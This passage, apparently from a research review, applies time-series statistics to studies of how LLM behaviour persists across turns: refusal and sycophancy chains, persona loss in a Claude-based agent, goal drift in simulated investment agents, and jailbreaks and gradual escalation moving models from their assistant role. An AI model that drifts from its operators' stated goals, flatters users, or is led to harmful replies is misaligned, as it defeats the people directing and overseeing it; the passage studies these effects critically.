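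A steady supply of original data makes the shock fade. Suppose a tenth of each new batch comes from the original source. If developers discard old batches, a deviation shrinks by a tenth each round and has a half-life of 6.6 rounds. If they keep all batches, φ is 0.9 and the deviation fades according to the slow power law. Keeping old batches dilutes a shock when it arrives but makes the remainder fade more slowly. For a shock at round 10, 9 percent remains at round 20 if developers keep old batches, compared with 35 percent if they discard them. At round 40, 9 percent remains if they keep old batches, compared with 4 percent if they discard them.

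A language model is far more complicated than a bell curve, and developers usually filter what it generates before they train on it. A filter that rejected rude text would be a restoring force. If several copies of a model go through the same cycle separately, without filtering or fresh data, the random-walk account predicts that the variance between them grows in proportion to the number of rounds while their outputs remain varied. If the copies stopped drifting apart while their outputs were still varied, some force that the bell curve lacks would be holding them together.

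## Persistence estimated from recorded conversations

Conversations fluctuate even when nobody disturbs them deliberately, and researchers can estimate ρ from those fluctuations. ρ is well above zero if one unusually curt reply tends to follow another, and near zero if the reply after a curt one is as friendly as usual. The estimate applies to a deliberate insult only if its effect fades the way ordinary variation does. Researchers can't establish that from recordings alone, because they have no undisturbed copy of the conversation for comparison.

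### A regression over eight turns

Dongre and colleagues ran their eight-turn bullet-point task with and without reminders. In the runs with reminders, the user restated the original constraints at turns 3 and 6. The second setting was τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for shops and airlines. The test model played a customer with a fixed goal, and reminders of that goal came at turns 4 and 7.

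In both settings, the divergence from GPT-4.1 levelled off instead of growing. In τ-bench, it averaged between 5.8 and 6.9 for the three models tested, and reminders lowered these averages by 6 to 12 percent. To explain the levelling off, Dongre and colleagues proposed the recurrence

D_(t+1) = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

Here D_t is the divergence at turn t, g is its systematic change, η_t is a bounded random disturbance and δ_t is the effect of any reminder. If g is positive at low divergence and negative at high divergence, it acts as a restoring force toward an equilibrium D*. They looked for such a force by fitting a straight line to the changes between turns:

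D_(t+1) − D_t = a + b·D_t + η_t

A negative slope b means that high values tend to precede falls. The equilibrium, D* = −a/b, is the point where the expected change is zero. All six fitted slopes were negative, which Dongre and colleagues took as evidence of a restoring force.

The Dickey–Fuller test, the standard test for a unit root, also uses this regression. Adding D_t to both sides gives D_(t+1) = a + (1+b)·D_t + η_t, so ρ = 1 + b, and a unit root means b = 0. The test statistic t is the estimated b divided by its standard error, and the test rejects a unit root if t is far enough below zero.

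Dongre and colleagues published the slopes, equilibria and R² values in the table below, where R² is the share of the variation in the changes that the line accounts for. The ρ and t columns are recalculated from those figures and are not their results.

| Model | b | D* | R² | ρ | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.957 | 1.8 | 0.494 | 0.04 | −2.21 |
| GPT-4.1 with reminders | −1.250 | 0.6 | 0.626 | −0.25 | −2.89 |
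| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.049 | 14.8 | 0.494 | −0.05 | −2.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with reminders | −1.007 | 15.7 | 0.278 | −0.01 | −1.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.432 | 20.4 | 0.723 | −0.43 | −3.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with reminders | −2.444 | 17.6 | 0.538 | −1.44 | −2.41 |

For a line fitted to n points, t = −√(R²(n−2)/(1−R²)) when the slope is negative. The calculation assumes n = 7, since eight turns give seven changes. The published rank correlations between D_t and the next change support n = 7. With seven points and no ties, a rank correlation must be a multiple of 1/28, and all six published values fit this. For example, −9/28 rounds to −0.321 and −25/28 rounds to −0.893.

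Under a unit root, t does not follow its usual distribution, so the test needs its own critical values. *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests* (MacKinnon, 2010) gives formulas for them based on computer simulations. For seven observations, the original formula gives a 5 percent critical value of −3.42 and the updated one gives −3.48. Both are extrapolations, because the smallest samples in the simulations had 18 and 20 observations. With either value, the test rejects a unit root in only one of the six fits, Llama-3.1-8B without reminders. An ordinary one-sided t test, with a critical value of −2.02, would have found five of the six slopes significant.

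With only seven points, the test could hardly reject a unit root unless the pull were very strong, so the five failures to reject are not evidence for one. The levelling off is also weak evidence. After eight steps, the forecast-error variance of a random walk is 8σ², compared with 7.5σ² for ρ = 0.99 and 4.3σ² for ρ = 0.9. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) used an augmented version of the test and found non-stationary levels of cooperation in groups, but a group average need not behave like a single conversation.

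The slopes near −1 could mean that the model recovers almost at once. With ρ = 0.04, only 4 percent of a deviation would remain one turn later. But independent random numbers around a fixed level would also give a slope of −1, with an R² of 0.5, and the fits for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B without reminders are very close to both figures. Those fits could instead reflect a score so noisy that it hides any slower movement.

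The row for GPT-4.1 suggests that noise is part of the explanation. A model's divergence from itself should be close to zero, and Dongre and colleagues report values below 0.05 over ten turns. But the fitted equilibrium is 1.8, and single turns typically differ from the fitted line by 2.7. Unless the test copy and the reference copy received different prompts, the measurement must have produced much of this variation.

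The slope of −2.444 implies ρ = −1.44, so a deviation of +1 would become −1.44 at the next turn, then +2.09 and then −3.01. The series would swing further from 17.6 at each turn instead of settling there. This contradicts the bound that Dongre and colleagues derived from their recurrence, which requires deviations to shrink at each step. The more likely explanation is that seven points, with reminders at two of the turns, are too few to estimate the slope.

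Dongre and colleagues also resampled whole conversations at random and refitted the line each time, a method called the bootstrap. The 95 percent intervals for b stayed below zero in every setting, so the negative slopes do not depend on one odd conversation. They offer the recurrence as a lens, not a full description, and warn that a reference model other than GPT-4.1 could give different estimates. Some of their summary statements are stronger than the table supports. They describe the rank correlations as below −0.7, but two of the six are −0.321 and −0.536. They also report a consistent fall in the equilibria under reminders, but Llama-3.1-70B's equilibrium rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

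### Short records and noisy scores

A negative slope is weak evidence of recovery because short records produce negative slopes even without recovery. For example, suppose a random walk moves up or down by 1 at each turn with equal probability, and only two moves are recorded. The regression has two points, and the line passes through both. The slope b is 0, the correct value, if the moves go in the same direction, and −2 if they go in opposite directions. The average estimate of b is therefore −1, which implies ρ = 0 for a series whose true ρ is 1.

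The bias arises because the regression estimates the level of the series from the same few points it uses to estimate persistence. A short random walk that happens to turn around therefore appears to be returning to a fixed level. The bias shrinks as the record gets longer, but it can matter even over decades of monthly data, as in the Japanese exchange rate estimates that Cashin and McDermott corrected for it. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) also found it in simulated conversations. In every simulated case with no true link between a score and a label, the estimated correlations between neighbouring turns were too low on average. A bootstrap does not remove the bias, because every resampled conversation is as short as the original.

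Measurement noise adds a second bias in the same direction. Suppose a judge scores the agent's curtness with some random error at each turn. The reliability r of the score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences in curtness. Since the errors at different turns are unrelated, the correlation between scores k turns apart is

r·ρ^k

With ρ = 0.95 and r = 0.6, the correlation between neighbouring scores is 0.57. Mistaking this for ρ would give a half-life of 1.2 turns instead of the true 13.5. Correlations at longer distances reveal the mistake. Two turns apart, the correlation is 0.54, but it would be 0.32 in a noise-free series with a true ρ of 0.57. *State Space Modeling of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process with Measurement Error* (2026) models microbiome data with separate equations for the hidden state and the noisy measurement.

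Some scores instead create persistence of their own. Schessl calculated 66 scores for each turn of 202 conversations with ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude. The average correlation between neighbouring turns ranged from −0.39 to 0.92, depending on how the score was built. Running totals had the highest correlations, because each total contains the previous one and so behaves much like a random walk whatever the conversation is about. Measures of change from one turn to the next had much lower correlations, averaging 0.17 for shifts in meaning. The size of these correlations may not generalise, since one of the four users supplied 79 percent of the data.

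Running averages have a similar effect. Dongre and colleagues plot the average divergence up to each turn, and the curves flatten out at about 0.7 for GPT-4.1, 15 for Llama-3.1-70B and 17.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Turn t moves the average by only 1/t of the difference between that turn's divergence and the previous average, so the curve tends to flatten even if the model's behaviour is still changing.

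The labelling procedure can also make behaviour look more persistent than it is. Schessl used a language model to mark manipulative replies, and neighbouring marks had a median correlation of 0.35. But the labelling model's input included a summary of the whole conversation and its own five previous annotations, so the correlation may reflect repeated judgements as well as real manipulation.

Schessl's conversations also differed in their average level on the manipulation label, and these differences made up 40 percent of the label's variation. If all conversations had shared one level, a correlation of 0.35 between neighbouring turns would have produced only 3.5 percent. Pólya's urn would produce such lasting differences, but so would differences in topic or user. An analyst who measures every turn against one common average will count these differences as persistence, whatever their cause.

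### Refusals, sycophancy and errors as two-state chains

Many behaviours are easier to record as present or absent than on a scale. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) studied three of them: refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear) and hallucination, which here meant any wrong answer to a factual question. The researchers built 100 conversations of 20 turns for each combination of model and data set, ordering the questions so that consecutive ones were similar in meaning. The main results cover three open models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B.

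Each conversation was modelled as a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. For refusal, the two states are "refused" and "answered". On SORRY-Bench, a set of mostly harmful requests, a refusal followed a refusal with probability 0.90, and an answer followed an answer with probability 0.67. The sum of these two probabilities is called the trace. It is 1 when the previous state makes no difference, because a refusal is then equally likely after either state, and the probabilities of refusing and answering add up to 1.

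The trace equals 1 + λ₂, where λ₂ is the second eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities. For two states, λ₂ is how much a refusal now raises the probability of a refusal at the next turn. On SORRY-Bench, this is 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57. Each further turn multiplies the effect by λ₂ again, so λ₂ corresponds to ρ and gives a half-life directly.

The table also includes two checks by Simhi and colleagues. In the first, they shuffled the questions so that neighbours were unrelated. In the second, which used only Llama-3.1-8B, they compared replies to the same question after different preceding states. Each coefficient is the sum of their two published probabilities, minus 1.

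| Behaviour and questions | ρ, similar neighbours | Half-life in turns | ρ, shuffled | ρ, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 0.57 | 1.2 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 0.59 | 1.3 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Sycophancy, user is right but unsure | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong but confident | 0.14 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 0.13 | 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
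| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Even the largest coefficients are far from a unit root. With ρ = 0.57, a refusal raises the chance of another refusal by 6 percentage points five turns later and by 0.4 points ten turns later. For the other behaviours, more than half of any effect disappears within one turn. Two closed models gave similar results for sycophancy and hallucination. Their largest coefficient was 0.40, for Claude Opus 4.5 with users who were right but unsure.

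Simhi and colleagues interpret the coefficients as the influence of earlier replies on later ones, but users asking similar questions in a row could produce the same coefficients without any such influence. If a user asks five questions in a row about making weapons and then five about rude jokes, a model that judges each question separately might refuse the first five and answer the rest.

The shuffled conversations support this alternative. They still contained earlier refusals that the model could copy, yet the refusal coefficients fell from 0.57 and 0.59 to 0.09 and 0.04. Simhi and colleagues conclude that earlier replies influence later ones only when the topic stays the same. That is possible, since a refusal to explain one weapon may be more relevant to a question about another weapon than to a request for a joke. But shuffling changes both the similarity of the questions and the relevance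 of the earlier replies, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Comparisons within the same question gave refusal coefficients of 0.17 and 0.05, so similar questions probably account for most of the original figures. The preceding reply still seems to have some influence, especially on sycophancy, where the coefficient fell only from 0.33 to 0.20. These estimates come from one model and only from questions that had followed both states, so they may not match the averages in the other columns.

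Simhi and colleagues also tested how far back the influence reaches. For example, they compared the probability of a refusal after two refusals in a row with its probability after an answer and then a refusal. They made the same kind of comparison over three turns. The effect fell sharply after the first turn back but stayed above zero at two and three turns. In a Markov chain it would be zero beyond the first turn, so the half-lives in the table may understate how long the last part of an effect takes to fade.

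The sharp fall also counts against the conversation model that weights every earlier turn equally, since a reply two turns back should then matter as much as the latest one. A discounted average fits the result better. But the result does not rule out the explanation based on similar questions, because an older refusal is further evidence that the AI model tends to refuse the current topic, even if it ignores its earlier replies.

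In another variation, Simhi and colleagues switched between two topics with every question. If question topics cause the clustering, refusals should be more strongly related two turns apart than one turn apart, whereas the reverse should hold if models mainly copy their latest reply. This comparison would separate the two explanations better than complete shuffling does.

Labelling errors can also make behaviour look less persistent than it is. Simhi and colleagues detected behaviours by searching for set phrases, and a manual check of 900 replies found that 6.5 percent were mislabelled. If errors occur at that rate, independently at each turn, and 73 percent of replies count as refusals, as on SORRY-Bench, the reliability of the labels is only 0.69. A measured coefficient of 0.57 would then correspond to a true one of 0.82, and the half-life would be 3.6 turns instead of 1.2. This correction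 does not apply if a model consistently refuses in words that the search misses, because the errors are then not independent. The correction also would not show whether the persistence comes from earlier replies or from similar questions, because it would increase both estimated effects equally.

Simhi and colleagues also measured how the open models internally represent the conversation at the start of each answer, comparing the average representation when a behaviour was present with the average when it was absent. The angle between the two was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal and 6 to 14 degrees for hallucination. Across the 18 combinations of model and data set, larger angles went with larger traces, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Simhi and colleagues describe this as a "geometric trap" that keeps a model in its current state. In the shuffled conversations, however, the angles stayed about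 the same while most of the persistence disappeared. A wide angle shows that the model represents the two states very differently, but it does not by itself keep the model in either state.

### Where conversations between models end

The coefficients so far describe small movements from turn to turn. Another approach is to let conversations run and see where they end. In dynamical systems, an attractor is a state or set of states that a system approaches from many starting points. If conversations that start differently keep ending in the same states, that suggests a restoring force.

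Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, recount earlier reports of this kind. In 2025, Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" state. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other, more than 90 percent of their conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to almost wordless symbols. In another experiment, models that kept paraphrasing their own text ended up alternating between two versions. Such a series has a stable pattern even though it never settles at one value.

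Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, such as the death penalty and free college. Some debates were between copies of the same model, and others were between two different models. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted the average for the topic. Debates between copies began in a shared region and moved apart, with each model's debates moving toward a different part of the space. The same pattern appeared when neither side had an assigned position, and selected debates repeated with three random seeds ended in similar places.

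The evidence that these end regions are distinct is weaker than Ko and Geiping suggest. They score each model by taking the average squared distance between its end points and those of the nearest other model, then dividing by the spread of its own end points. The scores run from 1.5 to 4.1, and Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. But the squared distance between two sets always includes the spread of both, so the score exceeds 1 by construction, and two models with identical end points would score 2.

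Another measure is the ratio of the variation between the models' average end points to the variation within each model. It ranged from 0.5 to 4.1 and was below 1 for five of the eight models. A permutation test found that end points cluster by model more than expected by chance, but only weakly. The models' debates therefore end in different regions, but those regions are broad and close together.

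The end points do not show convergence to a single point either. Between the first and last turns, the spread across topics fell for three models, including Gemini Flash, and grew for the other five. If a restoring force pulled all of a model's debates toward the same point, the spread should have shrunk for all eight models. Each topic may have its own level, or the debates may still have been changing when they stopped.

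Debates by different models could still have a unit root even if they ended in clearly separate regions. Suppose each model's debates follow a random walk with a model-specific step β and noise of size σ at each turn. If β equals σ, the average end point after 20 turns is 20σ from the start, while repeated runs scatter around it by only about 4.5σ. Each model's debates would end in a recognisable region, although nothing pulled them back and every disturbance lasted. Longer debates could distinguish this random walk from an attractor, since the walk's average would keep moving and its scatter would keep growing.

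Some features of the debates do appear to change steadily. Between the first three turns and the last three, agreement with the previous speaker rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1, while hedging fell from 0.39 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The subject of a conversation can also affect the direction of change. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how closely a model's internal state resembles its usual assistant role. This measure often declined during conversations about therapy and philosophy but generally stayed stable in coding. Trends like these could occur whether shocks fade or last.

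When two different models debated, they usually ended closer together than they had in debates with their own copies. The distance between their end points was 24 percent smaller on average, but it ranged from 68 percent smaller for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to slightly larger for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved from its own usual end point toward its partner's. On average, Claude Haiku moved 27 percent of the way and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67 percent.

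These percentages are probably somewhat too high. The point where a model's debate with its own copy ends is partly random, and it is both the start of the line and the baseline for the movement. If that point is unusually far from the partner's end point, the next debate will tend to end closer to the partner's even if the partner has no influence. But chance would not explain why specific habits spread. For instance, models that debated Claude Haiku began to comment more on the conversation itself, which Claude Haiku often does when it debates its own copy.

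A partner that argues at every turn applies continued pressure rather than a one-off shock. If a restoring force exists, the model should settle where that force balances the partner's push, which would explain why conversations end between the two models' usual regions. But a random walk with a constant push could also be partway between those regions after 20 turns. Replacing the partner at turn 10 with a copy of the model itself would end the pressure, making it a shock. If the model then returned to its usual region, and a forked run that kept the original partner did not, that would be evidence of a restoring force.

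## Experiments that disturb a running session

Because the researcher decides what changes, an experiment can show whether one reply influenced the next or both suited the same topic. Recordings alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. How to interpret a lasting effect depends on whether the disturbance had ended, whether its text stayed in the context window, and how many further steps the researchers observed.

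### An agent that lost its persona

In February 2026, a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 with a persona called Paul began to talk about Paul as someone else. The agent's software kept it permanently available and, between the user's messages, sent scheduled "heartbeat" messages telling it to check whether anything needed attention. After a series of these, the user greeted Paul on Discord, and the agent denied that it could send messages there.

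Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the loss of a persona to a software fault that supplied the persona only on the turn that started the session. On later turns the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478, while the conversation history stayed complete. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repeated heartbeats gradually displaced the persona, but 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt on every turn, including one that replayed the original conversation word for word, produced no failures.

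The main experiment reproduced this fault in 40 sessions and supplied the persona on every turn in 20 others. Each session received 1 to 15 heartbeats, then the user's original greeting. A session failed if the agent treated Paul as someone else, did not recognise that the user was addressing it, or answered the user with the fixed acknowledgement meant for heartbeats.

| Heartbeats | Failures, persona on first turn only | Treated Paul as someone else, persona on first turn only | Failures, persona on every turn |
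|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| 7 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |

If each heartbeat had pushed the agent a little further from its persona, failures should have become more common as heartbeats accumulated. The flat failure rate in the faulty sessions is only weak evidence against such drift, because a rate that starts at 10 out of 10 cannot rise. The sessions with the persona on every turn are more informative, since even 15 heartbeats had no visible effect. But only five of these sessions ran that long, so a true failure rate of up to about 45 percent is still plausible.

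The best evidence against accumulation comes from restoring the persona. When Fraile Navarro put it back into the system prompt on the turn with the greeting, all ten agents answered as Paul. In five other sessions, the agents had already spoken of Paul as a third party, and all five returned to the persona on the next turn, although the history still contained their earlier replies. An effect that had built up in the history should have survived. The agent's identity depended on the current system prompt. The persona's absence is therefore a continuing change in conditions, and its lasting effect is not evidence of a unit root.

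A single heartbeat counts as a shock. It had no visible effect while the persona was in place, but without the persona, all ten agents failed after one heartbeat. When a human conversation full of references to the persona replaced the heartbeat, none of 20 agents treated Paul as someone else. Recent history therefore seems to matter more when the persona is gone. The two exchanges differed in both content and sender, so the automation itself may not have caused the failures.

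In the original incident, the agent returned to normal conversation as soon as the user objected. In the experiment, the same objection worked in only 13 of 37 failed sessions. Even then, the recovery was mostly superficial. When asked who was speaking, only 1 of 18 seemingly recovered agents still spoke as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 controls that had the persona on every turn. These figures use a coding scheme that Fraile Navarro introduced after coders disagreed about replies that mentioned both Paul and Claude. Under the original scheme, the counts were 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.

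In another test, the greeting left out the name Paul. The ten agents without the persona made no visible mistakes, but all ten called themselves Claude when asked. A score based on ordinary conversation would have missed this. The persona was still missing when the agents answered, so their answers are not evidence that an earlier shock persisted. They show only that a correction in the conversation did not replace the anchor. All the sessions used one model, followed it for only a few turns after the greeting, and delivered heartbeats in much quicker succession than normal.

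### Mistakes and bad examples in the history

A maze experiment in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a true shock. The researchers placed an agent at a fixed starting point and gave it one of two invented histories, either four efficient moves (left, left, up, up) or a loop (right, left, right, left). They then ran 64 episodes of up to 60 steps.

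In one version the agent saw only the latest six rounds, so the planted moves dropped out of view early in each episode. A bad start still reduced performance over the whole episode, and the agent scored only 3.1. Another version used what Wan and colleagues call clipping, which let the history grow to twelve rounds and then cut it to the latest round. The score after a bad start was then 32.8. Clipping did not remove the effect entirely. Agents spent 12 percent of their steps at one position in the direction of the goal after a good start and 8.3 percent after a bad one. With the six-round window, the figures were 5.1 and 1.6 percent.

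This is what the sliding-window version of the conversation model predicts. By the time the planted loop leaves the window, the agent has added loops of its own, and a six-round window is long enough to contain one it can copy again, while a one-round window contains only a single move. The agent's position in the maze could also explain some of the effect, since an agent that has gone in circles is still near the start, where it faces the same choices. But clipping changes only the text, not the agent's position, so the text must explain a large part of the effect.

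Wan and colleagues also examined attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text when it produces the next one. As the history grew, attention to the model's own replies increased, while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same. When producing each new word, the model attended especially to words near the same position in its earlier replies. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer the actions it would choose with a shorter history reduced this pattern of attention by more than 10 percent. The model's average score across eight tasks rose from 68.9 to 72.5 with clipping. Wan and colleagues do not claim to prove that the attention pattern causes the repetition. If it does, such training lowers φ, the share of earlier behaviour that each reply copies.

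In other experiments, the user explicitly withdraws the disturbance. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, simulated users who posed a problem with some wrong values and then corrected them one by one, and others who supplied a problem's conditions gradually. They analysed failed conversations about problems that the model usually solved when given all the correct information at once. Using GPT-4o to classify the failures, they attributed 70 to 90 percent to the model's earlier replies rather than to a new mistake in the last turn. The final answer also resembled the previous reply about as closely when it was wrong as when it was right.

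In this design, the correction and the mistaken reasoning both stay in the context window, and Chen and colleagues score only the final answer. Another model also made the classification, based on a transcript. Replacing an earlier reply with a correct one and rerunning the last turn would be a stronger test of cause.

Sinha and colleagues replaced earlier replies in their running-total task and found that errors in the history led to further errors. As a remedy, they also tried telling the model to check its previous total at every turn, which left the errors in place. Gemma3 models became more accurate at first, but the checking used up the context window sooner, and accuracy then fell more sharply. Qwen3 models that reason before answering barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

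To see whether the effect occurs outside artificial tasks, Sinha and colleagues read published records of failed agent runs. They judged that agents repeated earlier mistakes in a way that resembled this effect in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33 percent on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These runs had no undisturbed copies for comparison, so the percentages roughly estimate how common the pattern is but do not measure its effect.

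*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used the same range of Qwen3 models with an easier task, adding 1 to a written counter at each step. Injected blocks of text harmed the counter far more than they harmed the rest of the work in each step. A counter has a unit root by construction. If a model writes 41 instead of 40 and then counts perfectly, every later number is one too high, even though the model's ability to count has fully recovered.

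*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) comes closest to measuring an impulse response, but the same distinction affects how to read its results. It compares runs of multi-turn science problems with and without a disturbance, turn by turn. Among effects that spread beyond the turn where they first appeared, 17.1 percent later disappeared and 82.9 percent lasted to the final turn. These figures exclude effects confined to a single turn, so the share of all effects that lasted must be lower. Some of the lasting effects may also be like the error in the counter, because a wrong intermediate result affects everything calculated from it.

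Some disturbances also had delayed effects. For one type, 74 percent of failures appeared only after at least two further turns, when the problem required the affected information. For three other types, 82 to 94 percent of failures appeared at once. An experimenter who checked only the next turn would have judged many disturbances of the first type harmless. The simple models of persistence don't allow for an effect that starts at zero and grows later.

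### Goals that outlast their instructions

In some experiments, the disturbance is a whole phase of different behaviour. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), agents managed a simulated investment fund in which shares were either profitable or low in emissions. The researchers used the system prompt to instruct the agent to minimise emissions, but to pursue profit first until the fund reached a certain size. This first phase lasted between 2 and 64 steps, and the researchers then observed the agent for ten more. By then the instruction to seek profit had expired, but the record of profit-seeking trades remained in context.

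The agents generally drifted further from the original goal when the temporary phase lasted longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right shares, even after 64 steps. It drifted notably only in the hardest version, where messages urged it to keep seeking profit and it failed to sell many of the old shares.

Arike and colleagues then changed the history to find out what caused the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with one token repeated to the same length, drift was much lower in almost every case, so distance from the system prompt was not the main cause. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's actions with random text, drift increased with the number of such examples. This suggests that the agents copied the pattern of their earlier replies, although most of the correlations behind this were not statistically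 significant. When they emptied the context but kept the portfolio of shares, longer phases no longer led to more drift.

The models in that study date from 2024. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models and changed the scoring. Arike's score for purchases added up everything the agent bought during observation, so a late recovery could not erase an early mistake. The new score depends only on what the agent holds at each step, so it can return to zero.

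Thirty steps of messages urging a different goal had almost no effect on the newer models. But when these models took over a 30-step history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and the messages continued, Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally drifted further over the next ten steps. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. When the inherited history instead contained a 32-step temporary goal that had ended, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps.

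In that last test, most of the other models recognised the right goal and bought the right shares with new money, but kept the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, because the system prompt told the agent to use its entire budget, including money already invested. Keeping the old shares also makes the effect of the shock persist in the portfolio. If an agent invests the same amount at each step and never sells, 76 percent of its holdings are still wrong after a 32-step temporary phase and ten steps of correct purchases, compared with 62 percent after a 16-step phase and the same ten steps. Longer phases could therefore produce higher drift scores even if every new decision were correct. This cannot explain all the drift in Arike's experiment, where emptying the context removed the trend while the portfolios stayed the same.

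Most models recovered better in a second simulation, in which the agent decided the order of patients in an emergency room. Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler task, the shorter history or the models' own values could explain the difference. A queue may also be easier to correct than a portfolio, since the agent can reorder it at any step.

They also tested whether a new anchor could override the history. They had the models pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited the system prompt to ask for low emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did so when it reasoned first. Without reasoning, it consistently kept to the old goal, as did Qwen3-235B. Paul's persona, by contrast, took effect again as soon as it was put back in the system prompt. Whether an anchor outweighs a contrary history seems to depend on the model, and a model's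 general obedience to system prompts does not reliably predict this. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at following the system prompt when a user message directly contradicted it, yet it was among the most likely to inherit drift.

### What moves a model away from the assistant role

A conversation can also move a model away from its usual assistant role without anyone assigning it another. *The Assistant Axis* reports that an internal measure of closeness to that role often falls in conversations that ask the model to reflect on its own processing and in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users.

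Its case studies describe three routes to harmful replies. Some users succeed with a single jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. Others escalate slowly, and some conversations lead to harmful replies because of their subject, even though the user never tries to cause harm. Only the single jailbreak could count as a one-off shock. In the other two cases, each new message adds to the pressure, so it is hard to tell from changes over many turns whether the effect of any one message would fade.

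*The Assistant Axis* uses activation capping to bring the models back, keeping the internal measure within a fixed range. When the conversations were replayed with the same user messages and the cap in place, the models gave fewer harmful replies and kept a stable assistant persona. Unlike the restoring force in a trend-stationary series, the cap does nothing until the measure reaches the limit, so a random walk with a cap would still wander freely inside the permitted range.

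The cap was active throughout each replay, so the experiment shows that it can prevent drift, but not whether a model that has already drifted would recover. To test that, researchers would have to switch the cap on after the model drifts, switch it off a few turns later, and see whether the model stays in its usual role.

### Reminders and how quickly they wear off

A correction can be a shock that moves the model's behaviour in the desired direction. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about school. They ran 1,200 conversations, each with 28 turns, 14 of them by the student. After every four turns, four judging models rated the strength of the ADHD symptoms shown on a scale from 0 to 54. In conversations without corrections, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

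Some corrections repeated the full persona description, while others were two-sentence reminders to stay in character. The software showed the model each correction for one reply and then deleted it, but kept the reply in the history. Each correction was therefore a one-off disturbance, and the uncorrected conversations provide a comparison.

Corrections after the second, fourth and sixth ratings slowed or reversed the decline only in the intervals that contained them. When the correction repeated the full persona, the rating rose by an average of 0.8 points in intervals with a correction and fell by 5.2 in intervals without one. With the short reminder, it fell by 0.6 points in intervals with a correction and 4.8 in those without. The averages for uncorrected intervals include the steep decline before the first correction. If that decline was about 8 points, as it was in conversations that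 never received corrections, the rating fell by an average of 3 to 4 points in the later uncorrected intervals. That is faster than the 2.4 points per interval in conversations without any corrections, which suggests that the gains from the corrections were disappearing.

Conversations in which the full persona was reintroduced on a fixed schedule differed significantly from uncorrected ones at the third, fifth and seventh ratings, each of which followed a correction, but not at the fourth or sixth. Most of the effect therefore seems to have faded within about eight turns, although a small remaining effect could have gone undetected.

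Such a quick loss is compatible with copying. The first corrected reply was only the student's fifth reply, so a model that copied the average of its earlier replies would carry over at most a fifth of the improvement.

Leins and colleagues also compared the fixed schedule with corrections triggered when the rating had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value. Triggered corrections worked no better overall, even though there were more of them, with medians of four or five per conversation instead of three. This is possibly because a triggered correction comes only after the persona has drifted, while a scheduled one can come sooner.

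The content of the correction mattered more. Repeating the full persona slowed the decline by 35 to 38 percent, and the short reminder slowed it by 22 to 27 percent. In a further condition, another model compared each symptom with its starting level and wrote instructions to correct the differences, which slowed the decline by 87 percent. These instructions act as an external restoring force because they respond to the size and direction of each deviation. This condition still used a median of three corrections per conversation, so the result does not show that a single correction lasted longer.

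### How much removing the text helps

The reminders wore off after the software had deleted them, but corrections can also fail while they remain in the context window. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) pressured models to accept false claims, then tried different ways to undo the effect in 14 combinations of model and data set. Only 2 of the 14 recovered when the user withdrew the claim. A reset instruction in the system prompt did no better, and telling the model to check its answer raised the number only to 3.

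Deleting the history or cutting it off before the pressure began led to recovery in all 14 cases, which is almost guaranteed because the model then receives the same text as before. Partial deletion is more informative. In five combinations with strong effects, removing the strongest-pressure turn left a gap of 0.41 from undisturbed behaviour. Removing the medium-pressure turns as well reduced the gap to 0.28, so the mildest turns were enough to sustain a considerable part of the effect. The gap disappeared only when every turn with pressure was removed.

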